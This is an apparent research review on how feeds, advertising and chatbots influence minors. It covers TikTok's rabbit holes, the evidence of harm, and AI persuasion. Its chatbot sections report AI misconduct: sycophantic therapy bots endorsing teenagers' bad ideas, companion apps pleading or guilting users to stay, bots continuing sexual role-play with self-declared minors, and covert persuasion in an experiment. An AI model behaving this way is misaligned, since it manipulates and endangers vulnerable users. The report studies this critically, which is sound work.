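Companies routinely test changes by withholding them from some users, and the design is scientifically sound. Comparing the two groups would show how much repetition the old ranking added, for teenagers as well as adults, and how much the safer version reduced viewing time. Bloomberg's account reveals the purpose of the experiment but does not answer either question, and a court has sealed the document. Two American senators asked in August 2026 why minors were in the group and demanded that TikTok release the full review, as Reddick (2026) reports in *Senators press TikTok over withholding of safety features for some users*. TikTok told Bloomberg that it invests significantly in safety and proactively removes content that breaks its rules, which does not address the 73% of Nasca's videos that broke no rules.

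A lawsuit in New York also alleges that TikTok gave some children and teenagers safety tools that did nothing, in order to measure the effect on use and advertising revenue. TikTok disputes this, according to Tech Times UK's *TikTok Gave Kids Fake 'Placebo' Safety Buttons in Twisted Tests* (2026). If the allegation is true, some of the teenagers who most clearly wanted a different feed did not get one.

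### The European Commission's finding on rabbit holes

On 6 November 2026 the European Commission announced in *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's 'For You' feed in breach* that TikTok had probably broken the Digital Services Act. In its view, TikTok did not properly assess how its recommender system can lead users into rabbit holes or do enough to prevent them. It considers endless repetition of videos about sadness, isolation or body image a danger to mental health, especially for minors and vulnerable adults.

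Martin (2026), in *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful 'rabbit holes'*, reports that investigators deliberately examined content that was legal and within TikTok's rules, which one official called the "least harmful" category. Officials gave the trends "what I eat in a day" and "SkinnyTok" as examples. They argued that one such video is usually harmless but hundreds in a row are not. The Commission's case is therefore about the sequence of videos, which no review of individual videos would catch, and not about removing videos.

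The investigators examined TikTok's own files and, with help from mental health specialists and system designers, assessed about 20,000 videos. They concluded that TikTok's ways out of a rabbit hole don't work. Dispersion is ineffective, refreshing the feed helps only briefly, and tapping "not interested" eventually stops having an effect. The Commission wants TikTok to base recommendations on what users explicitly say they want, not on signals such as viewing time.

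TikTok's own risk assessment for 2025 supports part of the Commission's case. As Isola explains, the company acknowledged that recommendations based on past behaviour can narrow what people see, and that repeated viewing may harm well-being even when every video complies with the rules. TikTok rated the risk as "Medium-High" before its safeguards and "Medium" after them. But that rating covers a group of risks, including dangerous challenges and social comparison, so readers cannot tell how TikTok rated rabbit holes alone. The assessment gives little information about how often similar videos follow one another or whether they become more extreme.

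Isola also points out that the report never says how much repetition TikTok's dispersion models allow. TikTok cites the number of videos it removed for breaking its rules on suicide, self-harm and dangerous challenges as evidence that the remaining risk is only medium. But dispersion applies to videos that TikTok leaves up, so removal figures cannot show whether a 14-year-old still gets a fifth video in a row about hating her body. This seems to be the most damaging criticism of TikTok because it doesn't depend on assumptions about how teenagers behave or which videos are harmful.

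TikTok told the legal news service MLex, which Dittmer quotes, that the Commission had made "fundamentally inaccurate" statements that distort how the platform works. TikTok also said it has a strong record of protecting users and gives them direct control over what they see. If the Commission confirms its preliminary findings, it could fine TikTok up to 6% of the company's worldwide annual turnover.

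Outsiders cannot yet judge who is right about the safeguards. The Commission understandably keeps its test methods secret so that platforms cannot design around them, but this prevents independent researchers from repeating the tests. Amnesty's results from its French accounts are consistent with the Commission's view, since the feeds still narrowed within 20 minutes four years after TikTok's 2021 change. TikTok could answer both by publishing how many similar videos in a row its teenage users see and how that number changed when it introduced dispersion.

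## What harm has been shown?

A teenager whose feed fills with sad videos is not necessarily worse off. To show harm, researchers have to compare how young people fare with and without such exposure. Randomised trials do this best, because chance decides who is exposed. In a natural experiment, an outside event exposes some people but not others who are similar, for example when a website opens at some universities before others. Cohort studies follow the same people for years and can show whether heavy use or unhappiness came first, but some third factor may have caused both. A single survey usually cannot show which came first.

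### Diet and product choice

Food marketing is the best-supported case of commercial influence changing what children do. In 2022 the psychologist Emma Boyland and colleagues pooled 80 studies, most of them experiments, with 19,372 children and adolescents. Those who saw food marketing ate more than those who did not, by 0.25 of a standard deviation (plausible range 0.15 to 0.35). This means the average child who saw it ate more than about 60 in 100 of the others. Marketing also raised the odds of choosing the kind of food advertised by 77%. If half of a class would pick biscuits without marketing, about 64% would pick them after seeing it.

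The results varied widely between studies, and the reviewers rated the certainty of the evidence as moderate at best. Most of the experiments measured a single sitting, so they cannot show whether a child who eats extra crisps after a video eats less at supper, or weighs more at 15. Lasting harm to health is a reasonable inference from a small effect repeated several times a day, but nobody can test this by assigning children to ten years with or without food advertising. The experiments also mostly compare marketing with no marketing, so they show that it works on children but not how much of the effect depends on disguise.

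### Spending

There is much less evidence that manipulative design makes minors spend more money. The experiments on sign-ups to unwanted services, described earlier, involved adults. Apple's refunds show that children bought things without their parents' consent, but not how many of those purchases the design caused.

*Child safety online*, by Fegert and Melchior, reports the work of an expert panel that the European Commission set up in 2026. It cites a Commission review which found that 31% of consumers had spent more time and money online because of addictive design, a figure that presumably rests on people's own explanations of their behaviour. It says loot boxes and similar practices may cause unwanted spending and compulsive play, and cites a survey that classed 12% of adolescents as at risk of problematic gaming. That survey cannot show that loot boxes put them at risk, since adolescents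 who already struggle to stop playing may also buy more loot boxes. The report lists minors' use of money online among the subjects that need more research.

### False and extreme beliefs

According to Fegert and Melchior, about half of children report coming across misinformation every week by the age of eight. In one American survey, more than a third of teenagers said that fake content online had misled them. This is closer to evidence of harm than exposure alone, but teenagers who still believe a false story will not report being misled by it, and the figure does not distinguish a fake celebrity photo from dangerous medical advice. Trials are scarce partly because it would be wrong to spend a month trying to give children false beliefs.

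The evidence on extremism comes mainly from police and court cases. Of 133 minors and young adults arrested in the EU for terrorism-related offences in 2024, 70 were under 18. Fegert and Melchior report that algorithm-driven content plays a key role in reinforcing radical ideas among minors convicted of such offences. Case files can show what a convicted teenager watched but not how many others watched the same videos without committing an offence, so they give little idea of how much the videos add to the risk.

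### Risky behaviour and self-harm

Teenagers who see and share more posts about alcohol tend to drink more, and each habit seems to encourage the other. Posts about drugs have a similar link with cannabis use. But a teenager who drinks probably has friends who post about drinking, so some of the link would exist even if the posts had no effect. The laboratory experiments on peer influence make an effect plausible, but they measured behaviour over minutes, and the surveys cannot isolate the effect of the posts.

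Fegert and Melchior say that seeing posts about suicide or self-harm may lead some young people to imitate what they see. But those who look at such posts are often already in distress, which makes it hard to tell how much harm the posts cause. Some also find support in them.

The cause of harm is easier to trace when the manipulator is a person. Members of an online network called 764 befriend isolated children, cut them off from the people around them, and blackmail them into hurting themselves on camera or recruiting others. German prosecutors have charged one suspected member, whose trial began in 2026, with more than 200 offences against over 30 children and adolescents. Cases like this show that online manipulation can do terrible harm, but not how common it is. The same is true of most reports of harm from chatbots.

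### Sleep

The evidence on sleep is better, partly because a trial needs only days or weeks to detect a change. Fegert and Melchior report that cutting screen use in the evening, for instance after nine o'clock, has lengthened sleep and made people more alert the next day. Teenagers who scroll late into the evening fall asleep later. These interventions limited screen use in general, so it is unclear from them how much of the lost sleep is due to autoplay or notifications and how much to long chats with friends.

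In Savanta's *Social Media Intervention Research 2026* (2026), commissioned by the British government, families with children aged 13 to 17 tried one of three restrictions, such as a limit of 15 minutes a day. Many reported better sleep and wellbeing. Alan Woodward, a professor of cybersecurity quoted in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to new policies announced on social media curfews*, points out that the roughly 300 families were volunteers, and that the pilot had no control group and no objective measure of sleep. The pilot is useful evidence that families can live with such restrictions for a month, but only weak evidence that the restrictions improve sleep or wellbeing.

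### The dispute over mental health

In *The Anxious Generation* (2024), the social psychologist Jonathan Haidt argued that smartphones and social media, along with overprotection and the loss of free play, are major causes of teenagers' worsening mental health. Since about 2012, American teenagers have reported more depression and distress, and their rates of self-harm and suicide have risen, though suicides began rising around 2008. Haidt attributes much of this to teenagers' social lives moving onto smartphones.

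The psychologist Candice Odgers replied in a 2024 review of the book that researchers had looked for large effects and found small, mixed or no associations. She added that troubled teenagers tend to turn to social media, which would produce a link even if social media did no harm. Amy Orben and Andrew Przybylski reported in 2019 that the association between technology use and wellbeing was very small. The British surveys described earlier also found that a fall in life satisfaction preceded slightly heavier use.

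Lloyd-Hurwitz and Przybylski (2026), in *Translating scientific evidence into effective policies for health and technology requires care*, mention other things that changed over the same years, such as economic conditions, anxiety about the climate, and greater awareness of mental illness, which leads to more diagnoses. Awareness is unlikely to be the whole explanation. Felton (2026), in *Notes on Randomized Controlled Trials for Studying Social Media Harms*, cites research showing that American emergency visits for self-harm rose substantially even after allowing for changes in how hospitals record them.

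Official bodies disagree too. Lloyd-Hurwitz and Przybylski compared three American reports published within 18 months of each other. The Surgeon General's office wanted policies to limit children's access further, the American Psychological Association called social media neither inherently good nor bad for young people, and the National Academies found that the research did not show changes in adolescent health across the population. The three reports cited similar kinds of study, but fewer than 1% of their sources appeared in all three. Politicians can therefore find scientific backing for different positions, depending on which report they cite.

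Cohort studies mostly find links that are modest but large enough to matter. *The Effects of Social Media on Adolescent Mental Health* (2026) followed 1,195 young people in Melbourne. High depressive symptoms a year later were 6.3 percentage points more common among those who used social media for more than two hours a day than among those who used it for less than one hour (plausible range 2.7 to 9.9). The estimated risks were greatest at 12 and 13. In London, *Social networking site use, depressive and anxiety symptoms in adolescents* tracked 2,350 pupils from age 11 or 12. Those who used these sites for more than three hours a day had 47% higher odds of more severe depressive symptoms at 13 to 15 than those who used them for half an hour or less (plausible range 12% to 93%). Both studies relied on pupils' own estimates of their use, which are often inaccurate, and neither can rule out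 unmeasured causes.

*Adolescent social media use and its association with mental health* reports a survey of pupils in Bradford, England, in which 10.7% had symptoms of anxiety or depression above the clinical threshold. The researchers estimated that the share would be 9.45% if no pupil used social media for more than three hours a day. In a school of 1,000 pupils, that would mean about 13 fewer with such symptoms, out of 107. Even this reduction assumes that social media use causes the symptoms and accounts for the whole link between them.

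In their July 2026 report for the European Commission's panel, Fegert and Melchior conclude that the risks to minors' physical and mental health are extensive, and that heavy use is associated with poor sleep, depression and anxiety. They acknowledge that much of the evidence is correlational, "allowing no causal conclusions", and describe the effects on adolescents' sleep and wellbeing as generally small and dependent on context. They say there is no medical evidence that social media causes "brain rot", but they see enough signs of harm to justify action and think companies should have to prove that their services are safe. This is a defensible judgement about who should bear the risk while the science is unsettled, but it is not a finding that social media caused the decline in teenagers' mental health. Some of the report's wording is firmer than its evidence. For example, the preface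 states without qualification that addictive features amplify these problems.

### Trials of using social media less

If social media makes people unhappy, those who use it less should feel better. Burnell, Meter and colleagues (2025), in *The effects of social media restriction*, pooled 32 randomised trials with 5,544 participants and found that restricting use improved wellbeing by 0.17 of a standard deviation. The average person who cut down had higher wellbeing than about 57% of those who did not. *Effect of Social Media Constraints on Mental Health* (2026) pooled 35 experiments with 7,160 participants and found similar improvements in depressive symptoms (0.22) and anxiety (0.19). However, a 2025 analysis of ten experiments in which people gave up social media altogether found no significant effect on good moods, bad moods or life satisfaction, according to PsyPost.

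These averages are small, and they may overstate the benefits because people know whether they have cut down and many expect to feel better. Some well-publicised results rest on weaker evidence. In *Social Media Detox and Youth Mental Health* (2025), 18- to 24-year-olds could choose whether to take a week's break. According to The Star's *Study finds mental health benefit to one-week social media break* (2025), several psychologists thought the study had limited value because it did not assign participants at random.

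Some trials barely reduced social media use. *Does limiting Instagram and TikTok actually improve mental health?* (Dolan, 2026) describes four experiments by Abigail Bradley, Andrea Howard and colleagues at Carleton University in Canada, with more than 870 young adults. The researchers told some of them to limit social media to 30 or 60 minutes a day, and found no improvement in mental health. In the first three experiments, screenshots from participants' phones showed that they had been spending nearly three hours a day on social media, and that those with a 30-minute limit cut this by only about 12 to 29 minutes. The experiments are good evidence that telling young adults to cut down does not help them much, but we can learn little from them about what would happen if people did cut down to half an hour.

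Nearly all of this evidence concerns adults. Burnell and colleagues included only samples of college students or older people, with an average age of 23. One exception is a Danish trial in which whole families gave up most of their leisure screen use for two weeks. Children's emotional and behavioural difficulties fell by about half a standard deviation compared with those of children in families who carried on as usual. But the 45 families in the screen-reduction group cut back on games and television as well as social media, so the trial cannot show which of these made the difference.

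A much larger trial has begun in Bradford, but it has no results yet. According to its entry in the ISRCTN clinical trials register, *The IRL Trial* (2026), the researchers, whose leaders include Amy Orben, aim to enrol 4,500 pupils aged 12 to 15. For six weeks, an app will limit half of the year groups to an hour of social media a day, with none between 9 pm and 7 am. The other year groups will have the same app without the limits. The main outcome is anxiety. The team hopes to finish its analysis by mid-summer 2027, according to the University of Cambridge's *Thousands of UK schoolchildren to take part in major study*.

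The Bradford researchers restrict whole year groups because in most earlier trials, participants quit while their peers did not. A girl who deletes Instagram for three weeks still goes to school with classmates who arrange their weekends on it. She may feel left out, and she is still surrounded by people whose ideas about looks and popularity come partly from the app. Felton therefore argues that trials in which individuals quit don't measure what Haidt describes, which is a whole generation joining social media and using it for years. Quitting may also not reverse the effects of joining, since someone who has spent two years comparing herself with influencers may go on doing so after she deletes the app.

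Felton concludes that small effects in these trials are little evidence against Haidt, but takes no position on how much of the decline social media explains. The argument is sound, but it also means that the trials provide little direct support for Haidt's claim. Longer or wider restrictions might not do more good because, as Felton acknowledges, the benefit of quitting may wear off. The trials are still useful to a parent deciding about one child, since that child's friends will usually stay online.

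Natural experiments better show what happens when a whole group joins a platform. Facebook opened to American colleges one after another from 2004, and the economists Luca Braghieri, Ro'ee Levy and Alexey Makarin compared students' mental health before and after it arrived. They reported in 2022 that students' mental health worsened by about 0.085 of a standard deviation. This is good evidence that Facebook's arrival harmed mental health across a whole community, but the effect was small, the study covered college students rather than children, and the site did not yet have today's feeds. Australia's social media age limit may eventually offer a test on younger teenagers, though Barnes, Hall and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing early effects of Australia's Social Media Minimum Age Act*, found little early fall in reported use among under-16s.

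### Why averages and hours can mislead

An average effect near zero can hide serious harm to a few people. Suppose 1,000 teenagers use an app, and researchers score their wellbeing on a scale with a standard deviation of 10 points. The app raises the scores of 950 of them by half a point and lowers the scores of the other 50 by 9.5 points, almost a full standard deviation. The gains and losses each total 475 points, so the average effect is zero. A larger trial would only measure that average more precisely. To find the harm, researchers would have to identify the 50 in advance, or at least know what sets them apart.

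An average effect of zero would also result if the app affected nobody, so it is not evidence that some users are harmed either. But there are signs that the effects differ between people. In a 2018 experiment that Dolan describes, students who cut down their use had fewer depressive symptoms only if they had many to begin with. Haidt and Zach Rausch, who also dispute that the effects are small, argue that averages understate the harm to girls. A coroner could reasonably conclude that social media contributed to Molly Russell's death, even if most girls her age came to no harm from the same app.

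Hours of use are also a crude measure of what happens to someone online. One girl may spend two hours messaging friends and watching football, while another spends two hours on dieting videos that the feed has chosen for her. In a study of screen time they count as the same. Fegert and Melchior report that passive scrolling tends to be associated with more depressive symptoms and loneliness, and posting or messaging with higher life satisfaction, though the findings are mixed. A trial in which people quit social media removes contact with friends along with the dieting videos, so the harm of losing that contact may cancel out any benefit of losing the videos.

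For the same reason, research on time spent cannot show whether infinite scroll or streaks harm teenagers. Finding out would take a trial in which some users have the feature and otherwise similar users do not. Fegert and Melchior recommend such trials and say companies should give independent researchers the access they need. TikTok's 2021 experiment with its feed shows that a platform can run such a trial on a very large scale. To study harm, the company would only have needed to ask a sample of users in both groups how they were sleeping and feeling.

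## What changes when the persuader is a chatbot?

Many teenagers now talk with chatbots as well as scrolling through feeds of what other people have made. In the United States, nearly three in four 13- to 17-year-olds have used an AI companion and half use one regularly, according to Common Sense Media's *Nearly 3 in 4 Teens Have Used AI Companions* (2025). The survey's broad definition of a companion includes general chatbots such as ChatGPT when teenagers talk to them about their day or their feelings.

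A chatbot differs from a commercial or a feed in ways that affect how users resist persuasion. It tailors each reply to the user, writes in a human-like way, may remember earlier conversations, answers at any hour, and tends to agree with the user.

### How a chatbot gets past resistance

A chatbot's reply answers something the child has just asked, so an attempt to persuade is harder to notice there than in a commercial, which is the same for everyone and has a clear beginning and end. If a boy asks how to get stronger, the reply might recommend a brand of protein powder among sensible advice about sleep. Without a label, he can't tell that one sentence was sponsored. Clumsy attempts are easier to spot, as when Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, began putting claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about baseball and sinus treatments in May 2025. *Eight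 weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) takes that episode as its starting point.

Understanding the purpose is harder too, because the child has to think about the company behind the chatbot. Children learn to ask what another person wants from them, and a child who correctly concludes that a chatbot wants nothing may stop there and trust it more. In *Exploring Teenagers' Trust in AI Chatbots* (2025), a study of Chinese middle-school students, one participant thought it too anthropomorphic to say that a chatbot "tries its best", since that attributes human feelings, intentions or understanding to something that isn't human. The same student still described AI as inherently rational, stable and trustworthy. Recognizing that a chatbot isn't human is different from persuasion knowledge, which would include knowing that a company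 decides how the chatbot behaves and profits when people use it.

A chatbot's memory mostly weakens the user's wish to resist persuasion. Stored conversations can reveal the user's weak spots, and the chatbot can bring up a quarrel or fear the user mentioned weeks ago. Memory also makes leaving harder, much as a long Snapchat streak does, because another app would have no information about the user. A child may well realise that the chatbot remembers but not consider who else can use the stored conversations. There is little direct evidence on how much memory adds to a chatbot's influence. In the experiment by Velez and colleagues, adults used a new chatbot for a month, and their average trust in it rose only from 3.27 to 3.42 on a five-point scale.

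Because a chatbot is always available, teenagers can use it when they are tired or upset and least able to hold back a first response. The Washington Times (2026) reports that in a survey by the research institute RAND, 19.2% of Americans aged 12 to 21 had asked a chatbot for help when they felt sad, angry, nervous or stressed, up from 13.1% a year earlier, and that most told no one. When teenagers keep these conversations to themselves, their friends can't question what the chatbot tells them.

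Agreement is the hardest of these to recognise as influence, because a girl who hears her own opinion repeated sees nothing to resist. Language models tend to tell users what they want to hear, a habit called sycophancy, partly because developers train them on people's ratings and people like agreeable answers. For *The Ability of AI Therapy Bots to Set Limits With Distressed Adolescents*, researchers presented ten therapy chatbots with six bad ideas from fictional teenagers, and the chatbots endorsed them in 19 of 60 cases. Nine of the ten supported a depressed girl's wish to stay in her room for a month, which could be mistaken for rest, and four supported dropping out of school. None supported trying cocaine, a more obvious danger.

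Teenagers do sometimes notice. One girl told researchers from Hopelab, an American non-profit, and Stanford that she had complained to a chatbot about a stressful class, hoping for encouragement. She wasn't satisfied when it suggested she might quit the class. Like the Australian children who resisted a biscuit advertisement because they thought the biscuit was unhealthy, she already had a reason to reject the suggestion.

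### Knowing that it is not a person

The best experiment on how minors respond to a chatbot's human-like manner is Kim, Xie and Yang's *I am here for you* (2025). They recruited 284 American adolescents aged 11 to 15, each with a parent, and showed everyone two short conversations in which a student complains to a chatbot that a project group ignored his or her ideas. In the "relational" version, the chatbot's replies included "But I care, and I'm always here to listen". In the "transparent" version, the chatbot stated that AI has no feelings and gave similar advice in a more neutral tone. The researchers registered their plan in advance, which makes it harder to pick out favorable results afterwards.

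Among those who expressed a preference or liked both equally, 67% of the adolescents chose the relational chatbot and 14% the transparent one. Parents chose differently, at 53% and 29%, though most of them still preferred the relational style for their child. The adolescents also rated the two chatbots on five-point scales:

| Rating by adolescents | Relational | Transparent |
|---|---|---|
| Human-like | 4.03 | 3.30 |
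| Emotionally close | 3.62 | 2.83 |
| Trustworthy | 3.95 | 3.64 |
| Helpful | 4.29 | 3.88 |

Kim and colleagues conclude that the adolescents found both styles about equally helpful, because the difference in helpfulness was not statistically significant. But that difference was larger than the difference in trust, which was significant, so the adolescents may well have found the plain style less helpful. The relational chatbot was also warmer, and the study cannot separate the effect of warmth from the effect of claiming to care. The adolescents also read someone else's conversation rather than chatting themselves. The results are good evidence about first impressions, but little evidence about what happens after six months.

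Evidence on younger children is thinner. Kim and colleagues cite experiments by C. L. van Straten and others in which children saw a robot as less human, and trusted it less, when it told them it lacked human feelings. So children can take in such a message, at least for a while. In Britain, 35% of children aged 9 to 17 told the charity Internet Matters that using a chatbot feels like talking to a friend. *Adolescents & Anthropomorphic AI* (Neugnot-Cerioli, 2026) gives the figure as 50% among children with special educational needs or a health condition that requires professional help.

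The evidence is mixed on whether children get better at judging how far to trust chatbots as they grow up. In *How Children Design and Reason about Trustworthy AI Chatbots* (2026), middle-school students trusted chatbots they had built themselves more than the quality of the design justified, while high-school students' trust matched quality more closely. However, the two groups had different lessons and settings, so age may not be the cause. In the experiment with parents, younger adolescents trusted the relational chatbot slightly more (a correlation of −0.15 between age and trust), but they did not see it as more human. There is no direct evidence for the youngest children, but a five-year-old who does not yet understand why commercials exist is unlikely to realize that a company is behind a friendly character.

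Older users usually know that they are talking to software, but this protects them less than one might expect. Namvarpour, Chang and Razi (2026), in *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other*, studied 3,930 Reddit posts about AI companions. One user knew the chatbot was not real but still felt guilty about pursuing someone at school because it seemed to hurt the chatbot. Another had a panic attack when the chatbot's site was down. Some said a chatbot continued sexual role-play after they had said they were under age or told it to stop.

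The posts cannot show how common these experiences are, because the researchers searched for words connected with attachment, distress and overuse and so were bound to find many examples of each. They also used a language model to infer from the text whether each writer was aged 13 to 17. In a test on 1,000 posts, 95% of those it labelled as teenage were labelled correctly, but it missed about a quarter of the teenage posts. The posts do show that a user can feel obliged to a chatbot without holding any false belief about it. This is the kind of manipulation Rudinow described, which openly plays on a weakness, and explaining to teenagers that AI has no feelings would not remove it.

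### When the user tries to leave

That weakness is useful to a company that earns more when people stay. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) studied how companion apps respond when a user says goodbye. The researchers had a language model play the user in 200 short conversations on each of six apps. After four exchanges the model said it was leaving, and the researchers classified the app's reply.

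Across five of the apps, 37% of the replies used an emotional tactic to keep the user from leaving. The share was 59% on PolyBuzz, 57% on Talkie, 31% on Replika, 27% on Character.AI and 14% on Chai. The sixth app, Flourish, which is designed for wellbeing, never used such tactics. The most common tactic was to suggest that the user was leaving too soon. Others included pleading, hinting that the user would miss something, and role-playing physical restraint.

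The researchers then tested these tactics on people. In the main experiment, 1,161 American adults (average age 42) chatted with an AI companion for 15 minutes and then sent a farewell. The companion gave one of six replies, chosen at random, and participants could stop or carry on. After a neutral goodbye, they stayed for another 16 seconds and sent 0.23 messages on average. After the line "before you go, I want to say one more thing", they stayed for 98 seconds and sent 3.6 messages. After a plea ("Please don't leave, I need you!"), they stayed for 42 seconds.

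Curiosity explained why people stayed longer after the "one more thing" line. Enjoyment did not explain the extra time. Anger helped explain why people sent more messages, probably to complain, but not why they stayed longer. Among the people who kept writing, three-quarters repeated that they wanted to go, and 43% were polite about it, including one who offered to come back after eight that evening.

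In a further experiment, 1,137 adults read such an exchange and said how they would react. Pleading and restraint made them much more inclined to quit the app and warn others. The curiosity line did not, although people rated it more manipulative than a neutral goodbye. Companies therefore have little commercial reason to drop the curiosity line.

No minors took part in any of this, and the adults were paid to be there and said goodbye on instruction, so few of them had another reason to leave. Still, the curiosity line worked equally well after five minutes and after 15, which suggests that it doesn't depend on attachment, and there is no obvious reason why teenagers would be immune to it. Pleading may affect teenagers more than it did these adults. Guilt explained none of the extra time in a 15-minute chat with an unfamiliar chatbot, but the Reddit users who felt guilty had relationships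 with their chatbots.

It is not clear that anyone at these companies wrote the clingy replies. Users create many of the characters on Character.AI, and a language model may imitate the possessive lovers in the fiction it learned from. This matters less under Klenk's definition of manipulation than under one that requires intent, because a company that can read its chatbot's replies and leaves them unchanged has disregarded whether it gives people good reasons to stay.

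### What teenagers report

In the largest survey of harm, criminologists Sameer Hinduja and Justin Patchin questioned 3,466 Americans aged 13 to 17 anonymously online. According to Florida Atlantic University's *60% of U.S. Teens Have Tried AI Chatbots, 11.4% Use Them Daily*, 60.2% had used a conversational chatbot. Of the users, 47.1% reported at least one of 13 bad experiences. The university's summary also gives that figure as a share of all the teenagers surveyed, but Gallagher (2026), in *Setting Boundaries for AI Companions*, gives it as a share of users, which fits the other results better. If it is a share of users, about 28% of all the teenagers reported such an experience.

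The study's abstract, reprinted in Neuroscience News' *Why Young Teens Are Vulnerable to Conversational AI*, breaks the figure down. A chatbot had asked 32.3% for personal information in a way that made them uncomfortable, and 23.1% felt manipulated or pressured. 18.7% said a chatbot had encouraged them to do something unethical or illegal, and 13.0% had received messages about suicide.

These figures measure exposure as teenagers remember and interpret it. The 23.1% may include teenagers whose companion chatbot pleaded with them to stay and others whose homework assistant repeatedly prompted them to subscribe. A chatbot that "encouraged" a crime may have been playing a gangster at the user's request. The survey also did not measure how the teenagers fared afterwards. The deaths behind several lawsuits against chatbot companies show how bad the worst cases can be, but a survey of this kind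 cannot establish how often a conversation ends in serious harm.

Thirteen-year-olds were no more likely than older teenagers to use chatbots, but they reported most of the bad experiences more often. They might be easier to pressure, but they might also use different apps, use them for longer, or answer surveys less carefully.

*How US Youth Use AI Chatbots* analysed what young Americans typed and found violent and sexual role-play but relatively few requests for emotional support. In Hinduja and Patchin's survey, however, 49.2% of chatbot users had turned to one for such support. These findings can both be true, because the survey counts a teenager who did so once, while the keystroke data show how much of the conversation such requests take up. The keystroke sample was not representative, though, and young people may also handle distress through role-play without asking for help.

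### How persuasive language models are

Nearly all experiments on whether a chatbot can change someone's opinion have involved adults, and the results have changed quickly. As late as December 2025, *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) pooled seven studies and found no overall difference in persuasiveness between language models and humans.

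Newer systems are more persuasive than people. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people. In the first, British adults rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or an AI, and rated their agreement again. Champion debaters, who had chosen the topics and prepared for about eight hours, raised agreement by 8.3 points more than a neutral chat did. The AI raised it by 4.6 points more than the debaters did, and by 8.2 points more than ordinary members of the public did. In another experiment, AI raised more than three times as much for Save the Children as professional fundraisers did.

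The AI's advantage seems to come from quantity. Its replies averaged 294 words and appeared almost at once, whereas the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers held the AI to human length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had practised against it. Tailoring messages to the reader may matter less than people fear. In *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, messages that an AI had customised were not clearly more persuasive than a single generic one. LSE's *Chatbots can influence political views, new study finds* (2025) reports that the most persuasive arguments tended to be the least accurate.

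Changing an opinion is also different from changing what someone does. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026), the approaches that changed attitudes most were not the ones that got people to act.

In all these studies, somebody set up the conversation. Velez and colleagues tested what happens when the subject comes up on its own, by giving 3,160 American voters a chatbot to use for everyday tasks. For eight weeks, one group's version quietly argued against the user's view of universal basic income, a regular payment from the government to everyone, whenever the subject came up naturally. Opinions shifted by 0.034 of a standard deviation. In another group, a single open argument with a chatbot at the end shifted opinions by 0.36, about ten times as much. The hidden version had few chances to argue, since 40% of its group never saw basic income mentioned,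 even after the researchers added prompts that encouraged people to talk about economics.

### What this implies for minors

No published experiment appears to have tested whether a language model can change minors' opinions. The nearest evidence comes from health chatbots. The review *Evidence and Future Directions for Pediatric Health Care Chatbots* describes a chatbot for adolescents that was associated with a 60% cut in the sugar they drank each week, though studies of this kind mostly relied on reports from participants or their carers. Another chatbot, which promoted HIV-prevention medicine to adolescent men who have sex with men, led to lower uptake than peer-based approaches. *Effects of low-intensity secondary theory-based Chatbot intervention for adolescents with digital addictions* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) is the plan for a randomised trial of a motivational chatbot, which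 has no results yet.

A chatbot would probably persuade minors at least as much as it persuades adults. In the first Science Museum experiment, 12- to 14-year-olds moved their own ratings much further towards other people's than adults did. The AI's lead over human persuaders was also somewhat larger among adults who knew less about the issue, and young teenagers know little about most issues. But the AI persuaded adults with long, dense replies, which many 12-year-olds would not finish.

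The reassuring result from the eight-week experiment applies less well to teenagers. Adults seldom bring up basic income, so the chatbot had few chances to argue about it. But a girl who talks to a companion chatbot every night about her weight, her friends and whether to tell her parents something gives it a chance to influence her in almost every message, on the subjects where bad influence could do the most harm. Her chats would also be more like the single open conversation than the eight weeks of passing remarks.

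### Do lonely teenagers seek chatbots, or do chatbots make them lonelier?

Young users have good reasons for liking chatbots. *Restoration, Exploration and Transformation* (Blake, Carter and Velloso, 2026) analysed Discord discussions among 4,172 users of Character.AI, half of them aged 13 to 17. They used characters to calm down, make up stories and try out who they might be, and 59% had created characters of their own. The study describes enthusiasts using an earlier version of the product, as Character.AI has since ended open-ended chats for under-18s.

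Some benefits carry over into life offline. One writer in the Reddit study tried different pronouns with a chatbot because it felt less awkward than trying them with a person. Another gained the confidence to confess to a crush by practising romantic conversations. In Common Sense Media's survey, 11% of teenagers had used companions to build up the courage to stand up for themselves, according to CBS News. Bangor University's *New report shines a light on how teenagers are using AI companions* (2026) describes a survey of 1,009 British teenagers. For most of them, companions do not seem to be replacing friendships, though a smaller group uses them much more intensely.

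The link with loneliness and distress is fairly consistent. In the experiment with parents, adolescents who preferred the relational chatbot had worse family relationships than those who preferred the transparent one (46.6 against 51.9, on a scale with a standard deviation of 10) and more anxiety (51.3 against 44.9). Only about 35 adolescents preferred the transparent chatbot, so the estimates of these gaps are imprecise. Kim and colleagues also cite a Danish study in which high-school students who had supportive conversations with chatbots were lonelier than students who did not use chatbots.

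Neither comparison can show which came first. Some evidence suggests that unhappy teenagers go looking for company. Kim and colleagues cite research in which anxiety and depression at 13 predicted stronger social and escapist motives for using technology later, and these motives can lead to dependence on AI. They may find company in the short run, since adults in earlier research by De Freitas's team felt less lonely after talking to an AI companion.

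The case that chatbots make teenagers lonelier rests mostly on theory. Neugnot-Cerioli argues that adolescents learn to get on with people through disagreement, embarrassment and making up after a quarrel, and that an agreeable chatbot offers none of these. One Reddit user wrote that a chatbot had made it harder for real people to meet expectations. The theory is plausible and consistent with evidence that lonely teenagers seek chatbots out. A boy with few friends could feel better every evening but get less practice with people over the year, and a one-week study would record only the improvement. Surveys that asked the same pupils about loneliness and chatbot use every few months could at least show which usually rises first.

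## Can children be taught to resist manipulation?

Parents and governments often ask schools to prepare children for sponsored videos, addictive apps and chatbots. Lessons usually improve what children know about influence, but few trials have checked whether they also change how children behave. The most encouraging result comes from lessons that gave teenagers a reason to refuse.

### Lessons about advertising

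Advertising-literacy lessons teach children to spot advertisements, work out who paid for them and name the techniques they use. What children learn about advertising on their own does not reliably protect them, but lessons could still help by making that knowledge more complete or easier to recall.

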